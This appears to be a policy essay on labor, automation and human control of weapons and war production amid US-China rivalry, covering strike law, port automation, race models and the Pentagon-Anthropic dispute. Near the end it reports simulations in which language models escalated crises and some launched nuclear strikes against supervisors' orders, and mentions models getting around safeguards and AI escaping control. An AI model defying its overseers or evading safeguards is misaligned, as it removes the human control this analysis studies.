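The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the president intervene in a strike or lockout that would endanger national health or safety. The president appoints a board of inquiry and can then ask a federal court to order everyone back to work. The two sides bargain for 60 days, after which the National Labor Relations Board has 15 days to hold a vote on the employer's last offer and another five to certify the result. The old contract applies throughout these 80 days, so the employer can't use them to bring in a machine that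 the contract forbids. If the workers reject the offer, they can then strike.

President George W. Bush used this power in 2002 in a dispute about automation. West Coast port employers wanted scanners and tracking software that would remove clerks' jobs, and they locked out the dockworkers when talks broke down. Ten days later a court reopened the ports. Before the 80 days were up, the union had accepted the technology in return for job guarantees for existing clerks and better pensions. The injunction may have helped by keeping both sides at the table, but the employers still had to make concessions to get the technology.

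### What governments did with wartime labor powers

The Second World War is the best test of whether stronger labor powers lead to more machines, because American officials then had nearly all the powers they now lack. In December 1941, union leaders promised not to strike during the war. A month later, President Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board to settle disputes, and it soon controlled wages as well.

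In return, the board usually protected unions from losing members by giving workers 15 days to leave their union and requiring those who didn't to stay until the contract ended. Union membership rose from about 10 million to nearly 15 million during the war. Workers still walked out without union leaders' approval. In 1944 there were nearly 5,000 strikes, more than in any previous year, though most were short.

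Roosevelt also seized workplaces, and his reasons varied:

- **North American Aviation, 1941.** Soldiers broke a strike at this California aircraft plant six months before the United States entered the war. The strikers went back to work and soon won a large pay rise.
- **Coal mines, 1943.** About half a million miners struck despite the pledge. The government took over the mines, and the miners ended up with more pay, partly for time spent traveling underground.
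- **Montgomery Ward, 1944.** The retailer's chairman refused to obey the board's order on union membership, so soldiers carried him out of his office.
- **Philadelphia's transit system, 1944.** White workers struck because the company was training eight Black workers to drive streetcars. The Army took over and ended the strike, which opened these jobs to more people.

Each seizure was meant to get people working, not to replace them. After the coal strikes, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto to give him explicit power to seize plants. The law required a seized plant to keep the terms of employment it had on the day of the seizure unless the War Labor Board changed them. Only the workers or the government agency running the plant could ask the Board to do so, so the owner couldn't use a seizure to rewrite the terms.

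The no-strike pledge may have helped mechanization indirectly. Aircraft plants were switching to assembly lines, and workers who objected to the new pace had lost their main means of resisting it. British unions went further, letting less-skilled workers and new machines into jobs they had reserved for craftsmen. In return, Parliament promised in 1942 to restore the old practices after the war. Another British rule barred employers in essential industries from dismissing workers, and workers from quitting, without an official's permission.

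President Truman ran into the limits of these powers after World War II. In 1946 he threatened to draft striking rail workers into the armed forces but never did, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) recounts. In 1952, during the Korean War, he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority.

The coal industry mechanized after the war with the union's consent. During another government seizure in 1946, the miners' leader, John L. Lewis, won a welfare fund that mine owners financed with a payment on every ton of coal. Machines that dug more coal then brought more money into the fund, and Lewis supported mechanization. The number of soft-coal miners fell from more than 400,000 in 1950 to under 200,000 in 1960. West Coast dockworkers made a similar deal in 1960, accepting new machinery in return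 for job security and an employer-financed fund for early retirement.

### Ports in the United States

The case for overriding labor ought to be strong at ports, because a strike can halt half the country's trade and the military ships equipment through commercial terminals. Automated terminals need fewer workers, so in principle a strike should disrupt them less.

In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. President Biden declined to seek an injunction. The employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years, and both sides postponed a decision on automation. The union kept handling military cargo during the strike, which weakened the security argument for replacing its members.

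In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and publicly took their side on automation. He argued that the savings didn't justify the harm to American workers, and that the foreign firms using the ports should hire Americans instead. Trump wanted to compete with China as much as any recent president, but in this case his nationalism led him to side with the workers.

The contract that dockworkers approved in February 2025 runs until September 2030 and bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can still add partly automated cranes, but according to trade reports they must add a dockworker for each one. If a terminal bought 20 cranes and one person could supervise five from a control room, it would need only four supervisors but would have to add 20 dockworkers. The cranes might still pay off by stacking containers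 more densely or moving them faster, but they would save little on wages.

Security can also be a reason to avoid some machines. A Chinese state-owned company, ZPMC, made about 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports, and officials worry that someone could disable them remotely. Such an attack could do more damage at terminals that depend more on software.

### Ports in China

China has built dozens of automated terminals since 2017, when large ones opened in Qingdao and Shanghai. State media report that nine people in a control room at Qingdao do work that once took about 60. Chinese port companies are mostly state-owned, and they built many of these terminals on new land as trade was growing, so they had fewer dockworkers to displace than an American port would.

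Shanghai's Yangshan port ranked first in the World Bank's 2023 port performance index, which measures how long ships spend in port. But Salalah in Oman and Cartagena in Colombia, which rely mostly on conventional cranes, ranked second and third. A 2018 study by the consultancy McKinsey found that automated terminals cost 15–35% less to run than conventional ones but were 7–15% less productive. The ILA contract therefore probably raises American port operators' wage bills more than it slows the country's ports.

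Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals because the separate West Coast union accepted them in its 2008 contract. Even with that contract, in 2019 dockworkers contested a local permit for charging equipment that one Los Angeles terminal needed for its driverless vehicles. The operator got the permit after promising to retrain workers.

### China's powers and its fear of layoffs

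Beijing has much broader emergency powers than Washington. Once the leadership orders a mobilization, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition private property, order firms to switch to military production and take control of transport, energy and other industries. The state can also call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for support work, which would supply workers in place of machines. Beijing doesn't need the law for ordinary automation, as it showed in June 2026 when it told state-owned firms to open workplaces to humanoid robots.

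Chinese unions rarely obstruct automation. All of them belong to a single federation under the Communist Party, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. Workers still protest, and China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that closed in 2025, counted about 1,800 strikes and protests in 2023, many over unpaid wages. The Party fears that such protests could spread, which gives workers some protection that their unions don't provide.

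Arbitrators and a court have recently applied that protection to workers whose employers adopted AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities publicized the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer moved to AI and dismissed him. Chinese law lets a firm end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the firm's own choice, so it could not make the worker bear the consequences. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled for a quality supervisor whose employer dismissed him after he refused a cut in monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. The employer had wanted the cut because AI could do much of his work.

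These decisions guide other courts without binding them, and both concern software. They make dismissals more expensive but don't prevent a firm from automating. A worker laid off lawfully gets about one month's pay for each year of service, and a worker dismissed unlawfully gets twice that. On Guotai's assumption of 80,000 yuan a year, a worker with five years' service would cost about 33,000 yuan to lay off lawfully and 67,000 unlawfully. That would reduce the value to the firm of a robot that does the same job, over two years, from 160,000 yuan to about 127,000 or 93,000. A factory can avoid the cost by leaving jobs empty when people quit, which is easy where turnover is high.

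Beijing is pressing state firms to try robots while its courts make it harder to dismiss the people those robots replace. This combination makes sense if the government wants the technology soon and the job losses later. These policies favor using robots in new plants and unfilled jobs.

### Who gains from a crisis

Rivalry makes strategic output more valuable, so a strike in a strategic industry hurts the government more. In the United States this has mostly strengthened workers. Miners won higher pay in 1943, during World War II, and dockworkers won limits on automation in 2025, during a trade war. Workers with scarce skills, such as submarine welders, are in a similar position. But most American factory workers have no union, so their employers can already automate without negotiating.

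The same leverage gives a government a reason to replace these workers eventually. It could pay them to accept automation, as the coal and West Coast port employers did. Paying 500 dockworkers $300,000 each to retire would cost $150 million, about a tenth of the roughly $1.5 billion cost of the automated terminal at Long Beach. A government that valued such a terminal for security might find this cheap. The ILA's leaders may refuse any such offer because they want to preserve jobs for future members as well as current ones.

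A lasting threat can also weaken workers, as in South Korea, where the law bars employees of major defense contractors from striking if they work on military production. Workers outside military production still have leverage. In January 2026, Hyundai's union declared that no humanoid robots would enter the carmaker's plants without its agreement.

American defense workers could lose the right to strike only if Congress passed a new law. Congress acted quickly in 1943, after coal strikes had angered much of the public, and it might do so again in a war with China. For now, officials who want to compel a company have only the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against the AI developer Anthropic in early 2026. The act gives officials no power over a company's workers.

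## Whether rivals would accept less human control

Removing human workers and removing human control are separate steps. A state could automate most of its war production and still control it, or it could keep all its workers but have them take orders from software that nobody checks.

### Degrees of control

Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out the three degrees of human control over weapons that the Pentagon distinguishes. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further help once someone has switched it on.

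A person can be in the loop and still have very little control. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), meaningful control requires a person to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, be able to step in, and answer for the result. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to examine any of them meets almost none of these conditions.

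Control can also exist at one level and be missing at another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a commander who orders an automatic battery to defend a port controls the port's defense, even though software decides when to fire each missile. The commander loses control if the battery starts shooting at airliners.

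The table gives examples from weapons, logistics and production.

| | Fewer workers, people still in control | Workers present, little control | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A drone that a pilot flies from far away | Gunners firing at targets that software picked, with no time to check | Seconds to minutes |
| Logistics | A cargo drone on a route that a soldier set | Drivers following a delivery plan that nobody reviewed | Hours |
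| Production | An unstaffed line that an engineer can halt | A full workforce taking its daily tasks from unchecked software | Days to months |

### Why racing states might drop their checks

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an American race with China to build AI smarter than people could become a race to the bottom on safety. Applied to weapons and factories, the argument has four steps:

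1. Human checks cost time or output, so a state that removes some of them gains an advantage.
2. Its rival can remove the same checks.
3. Each state fears falling behind more than it fears accidents.
4. The two can't reach an agreement that holds.

If all four are true, both states end up with fewer checks and neither ends up ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turns the argument into a mathematical model. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

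Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than *d*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower will therefore overtake if *e* × *s* is greater than *d*, and the safest level at which the leader can still win is

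*s* = *d* / *e*

or 1, if *d* / *e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If each team thinks the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the safety level falls to 0.2. Two such teams with no gap between them abandon safety altogether.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams of similar ability, full knowledge lowers the average safety level by a third compared with a race in which neither team knows its own or its rival's strength.

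The model assumes a single prize that the winner keeps for good. Factories and weapons aren't like that, since a state that falls behind in making drones can catch up. In a simpler example that fits them better, two states each get 5 if both keep their checks. If one drops them, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both drop them, each gets 5, because neither is ahead. Dropping checks also reduces a state's payoff by its expected loss from accidents.

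| Expected accident loss | Both keep checks | One drops them | Both drop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 each | 7 for the dropper, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| 6 | 5 each | 4 for the dropper, 0 for the other | −1 each |

A state that drops its checks gains 5 whatever its rival does. It gets ahead if the rival keeps its checks (10 instead of 5) and avoids falling behind if the rival drops them (5 instead of 0). If the expected loss from dropping checks is 3, both states drop them and end up with 2 each, although both would have had 5 by keeping them. If the loss is 6, both keep their checks without any agreement.

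Accidents could also hurt the other side. Suppose the total expected loss is 8 and half of it falls on the rival, as it might if an AI system escaped everyone's control. Each state counts only its own loss of 4, so it drops its checks, and both end up with −3.

Repeating the choice can weaken the incentive to race. Suppose the loss is 3 and the states face the same choice every year. A state that drops its checks gets 7 in the first year, but only 2 a year once its rival has followed. After two years it has 9, while a state that kept its checks alongside its rival has 10. In the argument, the rival's ability to match the move is a reason to race, but here it can be a reason not to start. This requires each state to notice quickly when the other drops its checks.

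### What checks cost in speed

The delay from human checks matters most in missile defense. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound and first seen 30 kilometers away arrives in about half a minute. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that warships have had automatic modes for missile defense since at least the 1980s. Once a crew member switches the mode on, the system fires without further approval. Militaries have rarely used these modes in combat, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

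Scharre expects this kind of machine warfare to spread over several decades, until swarms of drones fight along a whole front too fast for people to direct. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in time. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals turned to "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. But in October 2025 Scharre said that people still remotely controlled most drones in Ukraine. He expects cyberwarfare to automate fastest, because it doesn't depend on moving anything physical.

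Military supply can usually wait for a human decision. Between 2011 and 2014, US Marines in Afghanistan used unmanned K-MAX helicopters to carry more than 4 million pounds of cargo, partly to keep trucks off roads where bombs killed drivers. The helicopters flew planned routes while an operator on the ground watched and could take over. They replaced drivers and pilots without removing human control, and waiting a second or two for the operator didn't affect deliveries. Software that decides which unit gets the last shells is more worrying, because people may not notice a bad decision until a unit runs out.

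In production, supervision adds more expense than delay. A shell takes about three days to make at Scranton, so an engineer can check the next day's schedule without delaying any shells. If a plant's software proposes 400 purchase orders a day and one planner approves them all, the planner has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, which is too little for a real review. Ten planners would have 12 minutes each. At $100,000 a year per planner, the other nine would add $900,000, a small sum compared with the half a billion dollars the Army has spent on the Mesquite plant.

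A peacetime state with a few large arms plants therefore has little to gain from leaving them unsupervised. It might have more to gain in an economy like the one Binder describes, where production doubles in about a year and AI redesigns factories as it builds them. Reviewing every change could then slow growth, and a country short of skilled people might not have enough reviewers.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

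American policy allows weapons to select and attack targets without a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by judging the situation, deciding to use the weapon and then letting it operate alone. The directive also sets out how officials approve such weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive is the Pentagon's own policy. Congress has only required the Pentagon to report changes to it within 30 days and to report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves.

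In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wrote that the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it, but the memo doesn't define the word.

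Several of the memo's orders would weaken checks in practice:

- Suppliers should get new AI models to the troops within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for testing.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That would seem to include Directive 3000.09, though the memo doesn't mention it.
- Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI in seven leading projects. The public part of the memo sets no similar measure for errors or accidents.
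- Future funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions. An office that makes staff check a tool's output slowly could make the tool look less successful.

The seven projects include AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out attacks, and others for office work. The memo is the clearest evidence for the third step of the argument, because in it a minister told his department to fear delay more than badly behaved software. But it covers the military's use of AI in general and contains very little about factories, beyond naming advanced manufacturing as an area that must "push the pace".

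The White House became more cautious within five months. On 2 June, President Trump set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release. In a memorandum four days later, he again called for faster adoption of AI but required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems used for national security. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their safeguards. In terms of the two-state example, officials seem to have raised their estimate of the accident loss.

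Congress is also pushing for both faster adoption and more oversight. Both armed services committees wanted the 2026 defense bill to speed up the use of commercial AI and to create teams that oversee AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. A Senate panel has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

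Hegseth is still pressing ahead with autonomous weapons. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had received deadlines for setting it up. The command could strengthen human control by giving somebody clear responsibility for these weapons, or weaken it by giving an organization a reason to want more of them, so its rules will matter more than its existence. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

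### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers couldn't add limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used, wanted to keep its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defense, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

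On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- In California, a federal judge ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".
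- In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

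The dispute shows that the government will punish a supplier that insists on a limit, even if that means losing a model it relies on. That could discourage other AI companies from setting limits. The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wants weapons without human control. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the military was using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to such use.

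Both sides also claimed to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted people to make the decisions it thought its software would get wrong. The government wanted elected and appointed officials, rather than a company, to decide how the military uses its tools. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A military that depends on a model its maker can change has also given up some control. But putting officials in charge protects the chain of command without making the software more reliable.

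### China's military

Chinese military writers have openly discussed the loss of human control. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, surveyed their work in 2017 and found that some predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds. China's armed forces now describe the future of war as "intelligentized", meaning that AI is used in everything from sensors to command.

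China has a particular reason to trust software. Its army has not fought a major war since 1979, and Xi Jinping has criticized officers who can't judge a situation or make a decision under pressure. A commander who doubts his officers may prefer to rely on software. But the Communist Party also insists on absolute control of the army, which is hard to reconcile with weapons that make their own decisions. Articles in military journals are not orders, and nobody outside the Chinese military knows how it would resolve this tension in a war.

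China's diplomacy leaves room for autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told the United Nations that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few real weapons would meet. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, but a mistaken belief that it is could lead American officials to drop their own checks.

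### Reasons to keep people in charge

Commanders have their own reasons to want control, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill their own troops or start a fight they didn't choose. Scharre says senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, although policy doesn't require it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Army Ranger who fought in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment. During this year's war with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions. Press reports credited AI with helping it strike an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, so each person may have had little time to decide.

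Scharre thinks militaries gain most from a new technology by finding the best way to use it, so he sees the American contest with China as one over adoption. An army that learned when to trust its software could beat one that removed people sooner. He also thinks it may be worth keeping people in charge even if AI becomes better at many of their decisions. But he expects battlefield results to decide the matter, and armies that have not fought recently can't be sure what works.

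Tests of AI models give commanders some reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders. Those models are now well out of date, and they faced no real consequences in a simulation, but better reasoning did not reduce the problem in the later study.

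The public is also wary. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Support for military AI fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people see dangerous technology as something their country can't do without, which would fit the third step of the argument.

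States' clearest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A false alarm in 1983 illustrates why. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false because a real attack would have been much larger. Scharre points out that nobody can train an AI on surprise nuclear attacks or test it against them.

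Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, though, the Soviet system still left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. Restraint is also easiest with nuclear launch, because an accident would do enormous damage and a state gains little from launching a few minutes sooner. A pledge about nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence of what states would do with drones or supply software.

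### Losing control without deciding to

States might also lose control without any official choosing to drop a check. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, the incentives facing the economy, culture and the state could cause each to drift away from what people want, until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. A planner who approves 400 orders a day has begun this process in a small way. If the orders are nearly always right, the firm won't hire nine more planners, and the planner may eventually forget how to do the job without the software.

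Removing human labor is different from removing human control, but it can weaken that control. Governments have had to listen to people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Miners won higher pay in 1943 because the country needed coal. If machines mined the coal, fought the wars and paid for the state, people would have to rely on laws and elections alone to influence their governments. Rivalry would speed this up if each government feared that keeping people in these roles would make it weaker than its rival.

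The weak point in this argument is that it ignores people's ability to respond. Dockworkers have kept limits on port machinery despite pressure from employers and foreign competition, and voters can demand that officials answer for automated decisions. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can stay in control of the things they care about without controlling every AI system directly, much as a city controls its water supply without voting on each valve. That requires somebody to set the goals, check the results and be able to change course, all of which are easy to neglect while the system is working well.

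### Limits that rivals could check

The fourth step of the argument, that no agreement would hold, is the best supported so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign that the United States and China will agree on arms control for AI, though he argues for a new détente built on such an agreement. Even agreements on nuclear weapons are weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

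Inspectors can't check software the way they check missiles. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz). No instrument can show whether a drone will wait for a human order, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors had left. In a factory, inspectors could count the people in the control room more easily than they could find out whether those people could overrule the software.

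Other proposals ask for less proof:

- **Confidence-building measures.** States share information and warn each other without agreeing to limits. Fujimoto and Benz think this may suit the present better than a treaty, since governments are still working out what they want from military AI.
- **A ban on weapons that act independently of people.** Some researchers have proposed this, but Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military advantages are too great.
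- **Circuit breakers.** Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre wants something similar to prevent a "flash war" that escalates faster than anyone can follow, but he concedes that armies have no good way to call a timeout.
- **Acting alone.** Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety whether or not China agrees, as well as seeking cooperation.

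Acting alone makes sense if accidents do more harm than a lead does good, as in the example with a loss of 6. A state could then also gain by telling its rival about its own accidents. Suppose the true loss is 6 but the rival believes it is 3. The rival will drop its checks and get 4, and the state that kept its checks will get 0. If the rival learns the true figure, it will keep its checks and both will get 5. Militaries usually keep their failures secret, and a rival might suspect a trick, but sharing this information needs no inspectors.
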